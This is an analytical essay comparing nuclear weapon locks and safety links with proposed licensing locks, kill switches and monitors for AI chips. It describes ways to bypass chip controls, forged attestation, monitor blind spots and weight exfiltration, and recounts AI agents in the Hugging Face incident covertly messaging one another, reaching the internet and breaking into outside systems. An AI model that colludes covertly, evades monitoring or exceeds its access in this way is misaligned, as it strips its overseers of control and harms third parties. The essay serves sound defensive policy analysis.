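Someone who has a weapon or a chip but no valid code must attack the lock. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) distinguishes two ways of doing this. An attacker can pick the lock, which means opening it without the proper key, or bypass it, like a car thief who starts the engine without touching the ignition switch.

The designers of PALs saw from the beginning that bypass was the harder problem. Adding digits makes a code harder to guess but doesn't stop a thief who works around the lock. One weapons designer thought that bypassing a PAL should be as hard as removing someone's tonsils from the other end of the body.

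### How the weapons laboratories protected the lock

The earliest PALs were simply attached to a weapon's circuits, and designers realized that a thief could wire around them fairly easily. So they moved the lock deep inside, among parts the weapon can't work without. In some designs they also disguised the switch so that nobody could recognize it without the manual. Hiding the lock requires a large enough weapon. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that atomic demolition munitions, which ground troops carried to their targets, were too small and simple to make the PAL inaccessible, so the military also kept them in containers that sensed tampering.

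Later PALs limited the number of wrong codes to make picking harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a lock allows five tries. A thief guessing at random has 5 chances in 10,000 of opening a four-digit lock and 5 in a trillion of opening a twelve-digit one. Without a limit, he could try every four-digit code in about 28 hours at one guess every ten seconds. Trying every twelve-digit code at that speed would take more than 300,000 years, but a machine entering a million codes a second would finish in under twelve days, so a long code benefits from a limit too. These figures assume random codes. A thief could easily guess an obvious code, such as all zeros, within five tries.

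The most important protection made a weapon unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory began work on this system in 1961, after setting aside the idea of an indestructible lock. By 1964 the laboratory had shown that it would work, and weapons with Category D and F locks received it. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables such a weapon until the weapons plant rebuilds it.

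The devices that hold the codes have similar protection. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a control device, carried on airborne command posts, that destroys itself with a small explosion. In tests, chip fragments a millimeter across survived, so engineers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimeter apart on the chip.

Stein and Feaver reported that the finished system was believed to prevent even someone with a stolen weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory from detonating the weapon without the code. Rival agencies attack the designs as part of weapons testing, so the claim rests on more than theory. But outsiders can't see the results, and Stein and Feaver themselves wrote only that the system was "believed" to be this secure.

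### The same protections in a chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building thousands of security blocks into a chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. The circuits that check licenses sit right beside the circuits that do the essential work, so altering one risks damaging the other. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. If only a few were disabled, the others would still halt when their allowance ran out, and a chip with some of its parts halted produces faulty results.

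A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, each block would need roughly 40,000 transistors by the paper's estimate. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, or about 0.5 percent of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that it takes extra space, power and design effort to defend a chip against electrical disturbances and against attackers who read secrets from its power use. The main version of the design doesn't need the second defense, because it stores only a public key and so has no secret to leak. The defenses against disturbances would still need room, but even if every block grew to five times its planned size, 10,000 of them would take up only 2.5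 percent of the die. Fitting thousands of extra circuits into a chip's layout looks like a bigger problem than finding space for them.

Having so many blocks helps most against unreliable attacks. Suppose an attacker must disable 5,000 blocks on each chip, and each attempt has a 99.9 percent chance of working without damaging the chip. The chance that all 5,000 attempts work is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 percent, so the attacker would ruin more than 99 of every 100 chips. With a 99.99 percent chance per attempt, the attacker would unlock about 61 percent of the chips. Nobody knows which success rate is more realistic, because nobody has built the blocks.

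The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. A single flaw in a shared design could open all of them, a common-cause failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore suggests putting several kinds of block in each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. This block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each monthly license must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years, an attacker who had kept every license would know at most half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next license. With a one-second delay per try, testing all 34 million or so combinations would take about a year and yield one month's license. The block only slows guessing, whereas a PAL with limited tries disables the weapon when they run out.

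*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a sealed enclosure around the chip, which is the closest match to a weapon that ruins itself. Sensors would monitor the enclosure, for example by measuring the electrical properties of a mesh in its walls, and a battery would keep them running when the power was off. If someone broke in, the device would permanently disable the chip, perhaps with a surge of stored electricity or a thin layer of material that burns out critical parts.

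### Attacks and countermeasures

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* considers seven classes of attack on the chip itself:

| Class of attack | What the attacker wants | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| License reuse | Unlimited use from one license | A new random number for every license |
| Execution bypass | To use only parts of the chip that no block controls | An audit to confirm that several blocks control every path |
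| Glitching | To make a security check fail by disturbing the chip | Thousands of separate checks at random times; detectors that reset the allowance |
| Physical tampering | To alter the circuits | Parts too small for most editing tools; security circuits beside essential ones; duplicate counters; enclosures |
| Secret extraction | To read keys stored on the chip | Storing only public keys; otherwise, a different secret in each block |
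| Supply-chain compromise | To add a hidden flaw during design or manufacture | Audits of the design; taking apart a sample of finished chips |
| Cryptographic weakness | To forge licenses | Several algorithms, some resistant to quantum computers |

License reuse, secret extraction and forgery are ways of picking the lock, while execution bypass, glitching and physical tampering are ways around it. A supply-chain attacker can prepare for either kind of attack. As with the PAL, the countermeasures against picking are more convincing because they rely on well-studied mathematics. Those against bypass depend on how well attackers can work on very small circuits, which is harder to predict.

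### When the attacker owns the hardware

A person who steals a nuclear weapon usually has one device and little time. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the designers also planned for a government that would steal a shipment of bombs and sacrifice some of them, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. Someone attacking AI chips may have bought thousands of them legally and can study them for years. A company that ruins 500 of its 10,000 chips while learning to bypass the controls still has 95 percent of them.

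A PAL has to hold in every weapon because one working stolen bomb is a catastrophe. Chip designers have a large advantage here, since one unlocked chip is almost useless for training a leading model. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker may need only one compromised device to steal sensitive data, but might have to modify thousands or millions to escape a licensing rule. A chip lock can therefore fail occasionally, as long as each further chip remains expensive to unlock.

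The main adversary in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a secret project with a billion dollars to unlock at least 10,000 chips, or at most $100,000 per chip. If disabling one block took ten minutes, a figure invented for this example, one machine would need 35 days to disable 5,000 blocks on a single chip and about 950 years to do the same on 10,000 chips. Ansari concludes that altering thousands of chips one at a time is implausible even for a state.

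Petrie and Aarne are less sure, because a state that openly broke an agreement could assign thousands of experts to the problem and turn a successful attack into a routine procedure. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers. Converting cards is much cruder than editing circuits inside a chip, but it shows that people will modify AI hardware on an industrial scale when it is profitable.

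Some attacks take almost no effort to repeat. An attacker who finds a flaw in the lock's logic may be able to use it on every chip with the same design. A backdoor added at the factory could affect a whole production run, and Ansari considers this the more serious threat from a state. New chip generations limit the damage somewhat, because attackers would have to start again if manufacturers fixed the old flaws in each new model. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in use for around three years.

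Guards make a larger difference. Armed forces protect American weapons and the devices that control them, and inspectors arrive without notice, so a PAL only has to resist tampering until help comes. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for comparable protection around sensitive AI models, with controlled double doors at every entrance, shielded racks and chips that run only signed code. But any guards there would work for the owner of the chips, and under a licensing scheme the owner may be the attacker. An exported chip has no equivalent of the American sentry on the German runway, who was there to protect the bomb from the host country.

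Inspections could partly replace physical barriers to tampering. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-evident if it doesn't prevent tampering but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. Ansari thinks this is the right standard for states and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and round-the-clock cameras, though they note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. Evidence of tampering deters only an owner who admits inspectors and minds being caught. It would do little against a smuggler or a state that had decided to leave the agreement.

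### What researchers have tested

In the most relevant public test, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated protections already on the market. They attacked trusted execution environments, the protected areas of server processors meant to keep code and data secret even from whoever controls the rest of the machine's software. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted keys from a fully updated Intel system and used them to forge reports about what a machine was running. They also ran AI workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's check that it was on.

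Chuang and colleagues' result is more damaging to schemes in which a regulator relies on a machine's reports about itself than to licensing locks. Petrie and Aarne suggest, for example, that a regulator could renew licenses only after auditors received evidence of how the owner had used the chips. If that evidence came from the kind of system that Chuang and colleagues broke, an owner might be able to fake it. The researchers did not attack a licensing lock, and the main kind of block in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* has no secret key to steal.

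The test also shows that estimates of equipment costs can be far too high. Earlier research had put the price of a similar setup at around $170,000. Petrie argued in 2024 that physical attacks on the firmware lock might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The point about repetition may still hold, but the test makes the argument from cost less reliable. The firmware lock also relies on security features already in the chip, and according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, these "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

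Intel (2025) responded to the research by repeating that it considers such physical attacks out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report the same position from AMD. Some users have since begun checking that the hardware is in a secure site, which again relies on guards. Recent research on chip security often excludes physical attacks too. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes built-in monitors to catch attacks that corrupt an AI model's stored numbers, excludes invasive physical attacks because they "defeat all non tamper resistant hardware equally".

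Sealed enclosures have a better record, though on smaller devices. The US government uses a standard called FIPS 140 to certify hardware that stores cryptographic keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with its highest rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best enclosures, and they could not estimate the cost per device.

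This protection is hard to apply to AI chips because they get so hot. One Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so its enclosure has to release heat while keeping tools out. The chips also need repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Nuclear technicians have a separate code that switches off a weapon's tamper protection for maintenance. Chip technicians could have one too, but an owner who wanted to bypass the lock would then try to get it.

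In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) listed a tamper-resistant GPU module as a project that still needed doing, and said that protection against the most capable states would need specifications beyond the current FIPS standard. The case for tamper-resistant AI chips therefore rests on proposed designs. It is fairly good against companies and smugglers but much weaker against states, and the public tests so far give no reason to be more confident about states.

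### Setting off the protection on purpose

A device that disables itself when someone interferes with it also gives an enemy a way to disable it. If a PAL allows five tries, a saboteur who reaches the weapon can put it out of action by entering five wrong codes. The United States would rather have a weapon disabled than stolen, but in a war a disabled weapon could leave a commander unable to carry out a valid order. This is the always/never dilemma again, and it means guards have to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

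An enemy might also trigger the protection from a distance. The barrier around some American weapons detects X-rays, because a thief might use them to look inside. A nuclear explosion releases much of its energy as X-rays, which weapons scientists have considered using to stop incoming warheads. The designers therefore had to make the barrier react to a thief's equipment without letting a defender's X-rays disable the warhead, and how they did this is secret.

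*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* sets a security goal that nobody can use the blocks to stop legitimate work. The harm a saboteur could do depends on how the protection responds when triggered. A detector in one of these blocks would reset the allowance to zero. Someone who could disturb the power across a data center might stop every chip in it, but the owner could restart them with new licenses if the site could still reach the authorizer.

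A saboteur who set off a self-destructing enclosure would do permanent damage. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures of various sizes, up to a whole rack or more. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators, and setting off an enclosure around it could destroy them all. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using many sensors that can each trigger the response alone, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one. This makes sabotage easier, because a saboteur has to set off only one sensor.

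The PAL offers a compromise, since the weapons plant can rebuild a disabled weapon. A chip could similarly erase a key that it needs to start, and the manufacturer could later install a new one. O'Gara and colleagues note that some commercial security devices already erase their keys this way. But if the manufacturer can reverse the response, a capable owner may learn to reverse it too. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the erased key only unlocked the chip's firmware, a single rogue employee could make all the owner's chips usable again by leaking a working copy of the firmware. A government would therefore want the chips it sold to a rival to destroy themselves permanently when tampered with, but the rival would have the most reason to refuse such chips.

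The rival would also worry about flaws the seller had hidden in the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state might add a backdoor that disabled the chips on a signal or a timer, or caused small errors that slowed the other side's research. Stuxnet is a precedent. This American and Israeli computer virus destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's 4,700 uranium centrifuges by changing their speed.

Buyers could take apart a sample of chips to look for backdoors. If one chip in a hundred had a backdoor, they would need to take apart about 300 for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the affected chips. They would then have to recognize the backdoor among tens of billions of transistors.

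## Unintended triggering and unintended stops

Nuclear engineers treat accidents and attacks as different problems because a saboteur looks for the weakest point in a safeguard, which a fire or a lightning strike does not do. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces safety, security and use control as separate disciplines at the laboratory. The PAL belongs to use control, and its code has to be secret because a thief will look for it. A safety device can respond to a publicly known signal, as long as an accident is unlikely to produce it.

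### The Goldsboro crash

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb fell free and smashed into a field. The other came down under its parachute, and the accident had triggered all but one of its safety mechanisms before it landed. Those mechanisms were designed to respond to a release and a fall, and the breakup had torn the bomb from the aircraft much as a deliberate release would have. The last safeguard was an electrical switch that the crew controlled from the aircraft. Nobody had operated it, but a short circuit in the disintegrating plane might have.

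On paper, the Goldsboro bomb had several safeguards, but most of them relied on the assumption that a bomb leaves an aircraft only when somebody drops it. A single structural failure defeated them together, a common-cause failure that stopped one step short of a nuclear explosion.

After accidents in the 1950s and 1960s, the government limited the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation to one in a billion in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident. American weapons still have to meet these limits. Under a related limit, if the chemical explosives around the nuclear core go off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be less than one in a million. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) also traces Sandia's approach to lessons from past accidents, incidents and tests.

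Engineers cannot test the second limit directly, because they would have to crash a million warheads. Instead, they calculate it from the failure probabilities of individual parts, which they can test. This calculation depends on the parts failing independently.

### Stronglinks, weaklinks and the unique signal

In a modern American warhead, the electronics that fire the detonators sit inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through small openings, and a device called a stronglink blocks each opening until it receives the right input. In Sandia Lab News (2013), an engineer compares one missile warhead's firing system to a vault with two doors, each of which opens to its own signal. One door is an electrical shutter and the other is magnetic. A sensor also keeps several circuits disconnected until the missile accelerates as it would in a real launch.

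A hot enough fire will eventually get through any barrier, so the weaklinks are designed to fail before the barriers do. One common weaklink is a capacitor whose materials melt at a fairly low temperature.

Tests and analysis gave designers confidence that a single stronglink would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. Two of them meet the one-in-a-million limit (0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001), provided that whatever defeats the first doesn't also defeat the second. Citizendium's *Weak link-strong link* notes that the two sets of links have very different designs for this reason. One stronglink responds to a signal from a person and the other to the weapon's flight, for example acceleration followed by free fall. A fall like the one at Goldsboro could at most open the second.

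The signal from a person has to be unlike anything a crash could produce. A simple switch closes when it receives current, which a damaged wire can supply. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, a Sandia report by Spray and Cooper (1993), describes a signal that communicates an unambiguous intent to detonate and is unlikely to be imitated by normal conditions or an accident. It is a sequence of 24 events, each one of two kinds, which allows about 16.8 million different signals. A modern stronglink locks up at the first wrong event.

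If accidents produced two kinds of events at random, like coin tosses, the chance of producing the right 24-event signal would be 1 in 16.8 million. But damaged equipment tends to repeat itself. If, for illustration, each event had a 90 percent chance of matching the one before, a signal of 24 events all of the first kind would occur more than 4 percent of the time. One published unique signal has twelve events of each kind and switches between them eleven times. The same fault would produce that signal about once in 700 billion tries.

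*Dependence effects in unique signal transmission*, another Sandia report, warns that analysts often neglect this kind of dependence, which can make an accidental signal more likely than they expect. It recommends communicating each event at the highest level of the system's protocol. If a computer stored the whole signal and released it on one command, a single fault could send all 24 events in the right order.

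The unique signal is usually unclassified. Its designers can afford this because keeping thieves out is the PAL's job.

### The conditions for a mistaken launch

Perimetr can't rely on leaders to signal their intent at the moment of launch, because they may be dead by then. The evidence of an attack has to come from sensor readings and silent communication lines, and other events can cause both.

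Barrett drew a fault tree for this case, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the events that would have to combine to cause it. His accident is a Russian launch through Perimetr in response to an American attack that has not happened. Every condition in this table would have to hold:

| Condition | How it could arise without an American attack |
|---|---|
| Russia has an operational system | Ordinary upkeep is enough |
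| The leadership activates it | Leaders believe they are in a crisis, perhaps mistakenly |
| Sensors register a nuclear explosion near Moscow | A terrorist bomb, an attack by a third country or a meteoroid |
| Communications with the leadership fail at about the same time | The same explosion, a cyberattack or a technical fault |
| The operator lets the launch proceed | The operator has too little information to tell the difference |

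A crisis can begin when only one side believes there is one. In 1983, Soviet leaders temporarily thought a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a nuclear strike, while the West saw no crisis. Blair reported that the crew only carries out mechanical procedures. If so, the last condition offers less protection than it would if an officer could refuse.

Requiring both an explosion and lost communications resembles the use of two stronglinks. Suppose that during a crisis each sign has a 1 percent chance of appearing falsely. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the false signs of an explosion come from events that also cut communications. The chance becomes:

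0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

That is about 1 in 1,000, roughly ten times as high, although each sign is as reliable as before.

A tenth is far too low for some causes. In Barrett's scenario, terrorists set off a nuclear weapon in the Moscow region. The sensors correctly detect the explosion and the blast severs the links to headquarters, so the second sign adds almost no evidence beyond the first. An attack by a third country, such as China, could be as misleading, since it would probably combine explosions with attacks on communications.

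The conditions are also more likely to occur together in a crisis. Russian leaders would activate Perimetr when tension is high, which is also when cyberattacks and heavy traffic are most likely to disrupt communications. Even the operator's judgment is not a fully independent check. Barrett writes that operators who know about American weapons for disrupting electronics may be quicker to interpret a dead communication line as part of a nuclear attack.

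Meteoroids, by contrast, arrive at the same rate in a crisis as in peacetime. According to figures Barrett cites, about eight a year explode over the Earth with the energy of at least one kiloton of TNT, and about one a year reaches 20 kilotons. In October 1990 American satellites registered an explosion over the central Pacific as a possible nuclear event. The Department of Defense took several months to establish that it was an asteroid, much longer than the hour the operator has in Barrett's scenario.

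The chance of such an explosion near Moscow is small. A circle with a radius of 50 kilometers covers about 1/65,000 of the Earth's surface, so a meteoroid explosion of a kiloton or more would occur above it about once in 8,000 years. If we assume, for illustration, that Russia activates Perimetr for one week every year, an explosion would occur there during an activation about once in 420,000 years. The explosion would also have to resemble a nuclear one and coincide with a loss of communications. Nobody can do the same calculation for terrorism or a third country's attack, but these seem more serious risks because one event could meet several conditions at once.

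### False alarms in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

The best-known nuclear false alarms came from early-warning systems, which detect missiles in flight rather than explosions. Both countries try to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor: satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radar that tracks the missiles. In 1983, Soviet satellites registered reflected sunlight as a missile launch. Radar helps catch errors like this because sunlight doesn't produce a radar track.

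Requiring satellites and radar to agree is less useful when the error arises outside the sensors. In 1979 someone accidentally played a training tape on the computers of NORAD, the North American air defense command, and the tape showed a large Soviet strike. The next year a faulty computer chip at NORAD falsely indicated that missiles were heading for the United States. Requiring agreement offers no protection against a fault in the equipment that reports what the sensors detect, unless someone checks the sensors themselves.

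The 1995 alarm involved a real rocket that Norway had launched for a nonmilitary purpose. On Russian radar, it apparently looked like a missile from a submarine. Barrett cautions that the available records don't clearly show that top Russian leaders ever believed it was an attack, though the incident is known as a near miss.

A rule that requires two signs is also hard to apply when one kind of sensor is missing. Barrett reports that Russia had no working early-warning satellites from 2014 until November 2015. During that period, its leaders would have had to rely on radar alone or do without a confirmed warning.

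None of the four false alarms involved a nuclear explosion, so Perimetr, if active and working as designed, would not have launched in response to any of them. The alarms are better evidence of the danger of launching on warning, which Perimetr was supposed to make less tempting. Barrett points out that in a crisis, leaders may have to decide before staff have resolved an alarm they would normally identify as false.

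### How long a license should last

A chip with an expiring license stops when the license isn't renewed, whether the authorizer refused or the network failed, so an ordinary outage can cause a false stop. A longer license makes this less likely, but it also lets the chip run longer after the authorizer decides to stop it.

Suppose that outages occur λ times a year and last m hours on average, and that a chip working constantly has a full license period of T hours left when each one begins. If the lengths of the outages follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare, the chance that an outage outlasts the license is exp(−T/m). The number of false stops per year is then:

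λ × exp(−T/m)

With four outages a year that average six hours, the results are:

| License period | False stops | Longest wait for a deliberate stop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | About 1.5 a year | 6 hours |
| 12 hours | About 0.5 a year | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | About 0.07 a year, or one in 14 years | 24 hours |
| 48 hours | About 0.001 a year, or one in 750 years | 48 hours |

Going from six hours to 24 seems worthwhile if a day's delay would be safe. But an AI that is breaking into other computers can do a lot of damage in a day, so the authorizer would still want to be able to send a kill signal to any chips it can reach.

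The table assumes a full license at the start of every outage. If the owner renewed a 24-hour license only when it ran out, an outage could begin at any point in the license period. The average chance of a false stop per outage would be (m/T) × (1 − exp(−T/m)), or about 25 percent. That would cause about one false stop a year instead of one in 14 years. The authorizer can avoid most of these additional stops by giving the chip a day's allowance at the start and topping it up every hour.

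Long outages may also be more common than an exponential distribution implies. If one outage in a hundred resulted from a disaster and lasted three days, the false-stop rate for a 24-hour license would rise from 0.07 to about 0.11 a year. For a 48-hour license it would rise about thirtyfold, to 0.04 a year, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from disasters. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licenses that last for days, along with emergency ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site.

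A longer license would not prevent the false stops that occur when a chip loses power and its network connection together. In Petrie's design the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the chip can't restart until the connection returns. If one outage in twenty came from a storm that also knocked out the backup power, the chips would have 0.2 false stops a year from this cause alone, almost three times the rate in the table for a 24-hour license.

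### When nobody can sign

A broken cable stops one data center, but if the authorizer can't sign licenses, every chip that depends on it will stop as its allowance runs out.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* considers the worst case, in which someone destroys all the keys that can sign licenses. This would permanently disable the chips. The authorizer could not fix them by creating a new key, because the manufacturer has wired the original public key into each chip. The thousands of security blocks that make a chip hard to unlock without permission all depend on the same signing keys, so without those keys they would lock out the rightful owner as well as a thief.

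Accidents could have the same result. Under a three-of-five quorum, the regulators lose the ability to sign if they lose three shares and have no backups. Shared signing equipment is as dangerous here as with theft, because one faulty update could erase every share and any backups that receive it.

Separate keys for different batches of chips limit the damage from a lost key, as they do after a theft. The manufacturer could also wire a second public key into every chip and have a different organization store the matching private key offline. Petrie's design allows more than one public key, but using one as a reserve is an inference from the design. A reserve would also give thieves another key to steal. Losing a PAL code is a local problem by comparison, because the weapons plant can rebuild a weapon that nobody can unlock.

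### The cost of each mistake

Unlike a mistaken nuclear launch, a false stop of AI chips is something the owner can usually reverse. New licenses restart the chips, although the owner loses some time and any unsaved work. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider security work as a source of "great cost and delays" to research, but the company could resume training after the pause.

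The evidence needed for a decision depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Let F be the harm from a false stop, M the harm from a missed stop and p the probability that the danger is real. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F from stopping and p × M from carrying on, so stopping is better when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a missed stop would do a thousand times as much harm as a false one, operators should stop when the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1 percent. By the same reasoning, a launch would require near certainty, because a mistaken launch would do so much harm.

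The calculation changes if hospitals or power grids depend on the chips, because a false stop could then kill people. If a false stop became a hundred times as harmful and the harm from a missed stop stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. A missed stop could also do more harm. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says that behavior like that in the Hugging Face incident could have been much worse inside a hospital or a power grid. Exempting such sites from the stop mechanism would protect them from false stops but leave a dangerous system running where it could do the most harm.

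### Recognizing a loss of control

A nuclear explosion produces light, radiation, a ground shock and a pressure wave within a short time, but the early signs of an AI out of control can look like routine computer trouble.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example. In May, AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages in an internal service for distributing software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and the security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the messages or understand what they meant.

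OpenAI restarted its tests, and the agents set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems during the following week. Booth recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew OpenAI's models were responsible. On July 19 a security alert at OpenAI led to an investigation, which connected the agents to the attack the next day. Almost two months had passed since the first warning signs, and OpenAI now says some of them should have led to an earlier response.

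### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August OpenAI described a monitoring system with several stages. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and available written reasoning for signs of data theft, attempts to defeat safeguards and similar behavior. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity.

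The most serious alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. For models at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and tests in which the models use tools. For the more powerful Astra, the monitoring requirement extends to all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

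Under this rule, staff pause when they can't rule out in time that a model is dangerous. They don't have to prove that it is. This makes sense when a pause is easy to reverse, but it also makes the number of false stops depend on how quickly staff can clear an alert. If the system produced ten top-level alerts a week, all false, and staff could clear nine in time, they would still pause something every week.

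For now, the pause depends on people, and if nobody answers the page, the activity continues, just as a chip keeps running when a kill signal fails to arrive. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company is working on infrastructure that would end evaluations if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. That would be a dead-man switch with a safe default. OpenAI eventually wants a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, and The Next Web (2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress on September 2 that its engineers were building one.

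A monitor in OpenAI's commercial service can already end a customer's conversation with an AI agent automatically. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells customers that a flag doesn't establish that anything went wrong, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but for its investigation OpenAI specifically improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behavior that had occurred. A different kind of attack might be harder to catch.

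Running a monitor repeatedly may not catch the attacks it misses the first time. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 in all ten trials. If each trial had been an independent check with a 50 percent chance of catching the attack, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten. Repeating a check with the same blind spot is like putting two identical stronglinks in a warhead, since both can fail for the same reason.

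### Waiting for better evidence

Perimetr was meant to let Soviet leaders wait for proof of an attack instead of launching on a doubtful warning. Similarly, if AI operators had a dependable automatic stop that they trusted to shut down a model that crossed a clear boundary, they might have less reason to halt important work at the first ambiguous alert. This is an inference from the nuclear case and does not appear in any of OpenAI's accounts.

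The argument for waiting before a full stop is most convincing where a false stop would be very harmful, such as at a data center that serves hospitals. Staff there could slow a model or restrict its access while they investigated, knowing that the hardware would stop if the situation got worse or if they lost contact. Where pausing does little harm, as in most research, staff gain little by waiting and should pause.

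Soviet leaders could wait because Perimetr was supposed to work after the first warheads had landed, but an AI stop has to work before an agent copies its weights to computers elsewhere, since stopping the original chips will not stop the copy. By the time the evidence is as clear as a nuclear explosion, the stop may be too late. The automatic trigger would therefore have to respond to earlier signs, such as an attempt to move the weights, and those signs are the most likely to produce false alarms.

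With an expiring license, the authorizer could respond to a doubtful alert by withholding renewal, investigating before the license ran out, and renewing only if the evidence cleared the model. A 24-hour license would give investigators up to a day before the chips stopped, but the model could do harm during that time.

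## Where the nuclear comparison fails

Locking a stored warhead disrupts nothing on an ordinary day, but an AI chip runs around the clock and someone pays for every hour. A 2024 estimate by Sastry and colleagues assumed that renting one Nvidia H100 costs about $5.60 an hour. At that price, shutting down 10,000 chips would lose $56,000 in rental income an hour, or about $1.3 million a day. It would also hurt the customers whose software runs on them.

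The designers of the PAL could make "locked" the normal state because locking a weapon had almost no drawback until a war began. A chip that is locked by default costs its owner money whenever its license fails to renew. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital economy makes up a tenth of US output, and they attribute much of its growth to people being able to do most computing without permission. Licensing would end that freedom for the chips it covers.

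However, it would cover few chips. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the advanced chips produced in 2022 and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips. They recommend exempting consumer hardware from any controls.

Accidental stops could also cost little. Under the earlier assumptions about network outages, chips with a 24-hour license would stop by mistake about 0.07 times a year, for about six hours each time. The owner of 10,000 chips would lose about $25,000 of roughly $490 million in annual rent. Storms that cut both power and the network would add to the loss, and the estimate excludes losses to users, such as a hospital left without computers. Still, an authorizer's refusal to renew the license is a greater risk to a commercial owner than a network outage.

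Constant use has the advantage of exposing some failures quickly. If Blair is right about the eight zeros, the Minuteman locks gave no protection for years, and Robert McNamara did not find out while he was secretary of defense. A chip that needs a new license every day tests the renewal system daily, and owners would complain within hours if the system failed. But they would complain only about chips that stopped without cause. Nobody would complain if the authorizer signed every request without reading it, even though that would make the lock as useless as a code of eight zeros.

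### Copying the weights

A thief has to carry a warhead away but can copy a model's weights over a network. If the weights took up one terabyte, a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second would copy them in about 13 minutes. If the chips that held the original had twelve hours left on their license, the copy would be running on chips without locks long before the original chips stopped.

Sastry and colleagues admit, in an appendix comparing chips with uranium, that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights. Weapon designs, like weights, are easy to copy, but past cases suggest that having them is often not enough to build a bomb. A government still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Anyone who has a model's weights can skip training, the hardest step. Removing a model's safeguards can also be cheap. In one experiment that Sastry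 and colleagues describe, researchers used $200 and a single GPU to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. Ansari adds that nobody can recall or patch a model once its weights are public.

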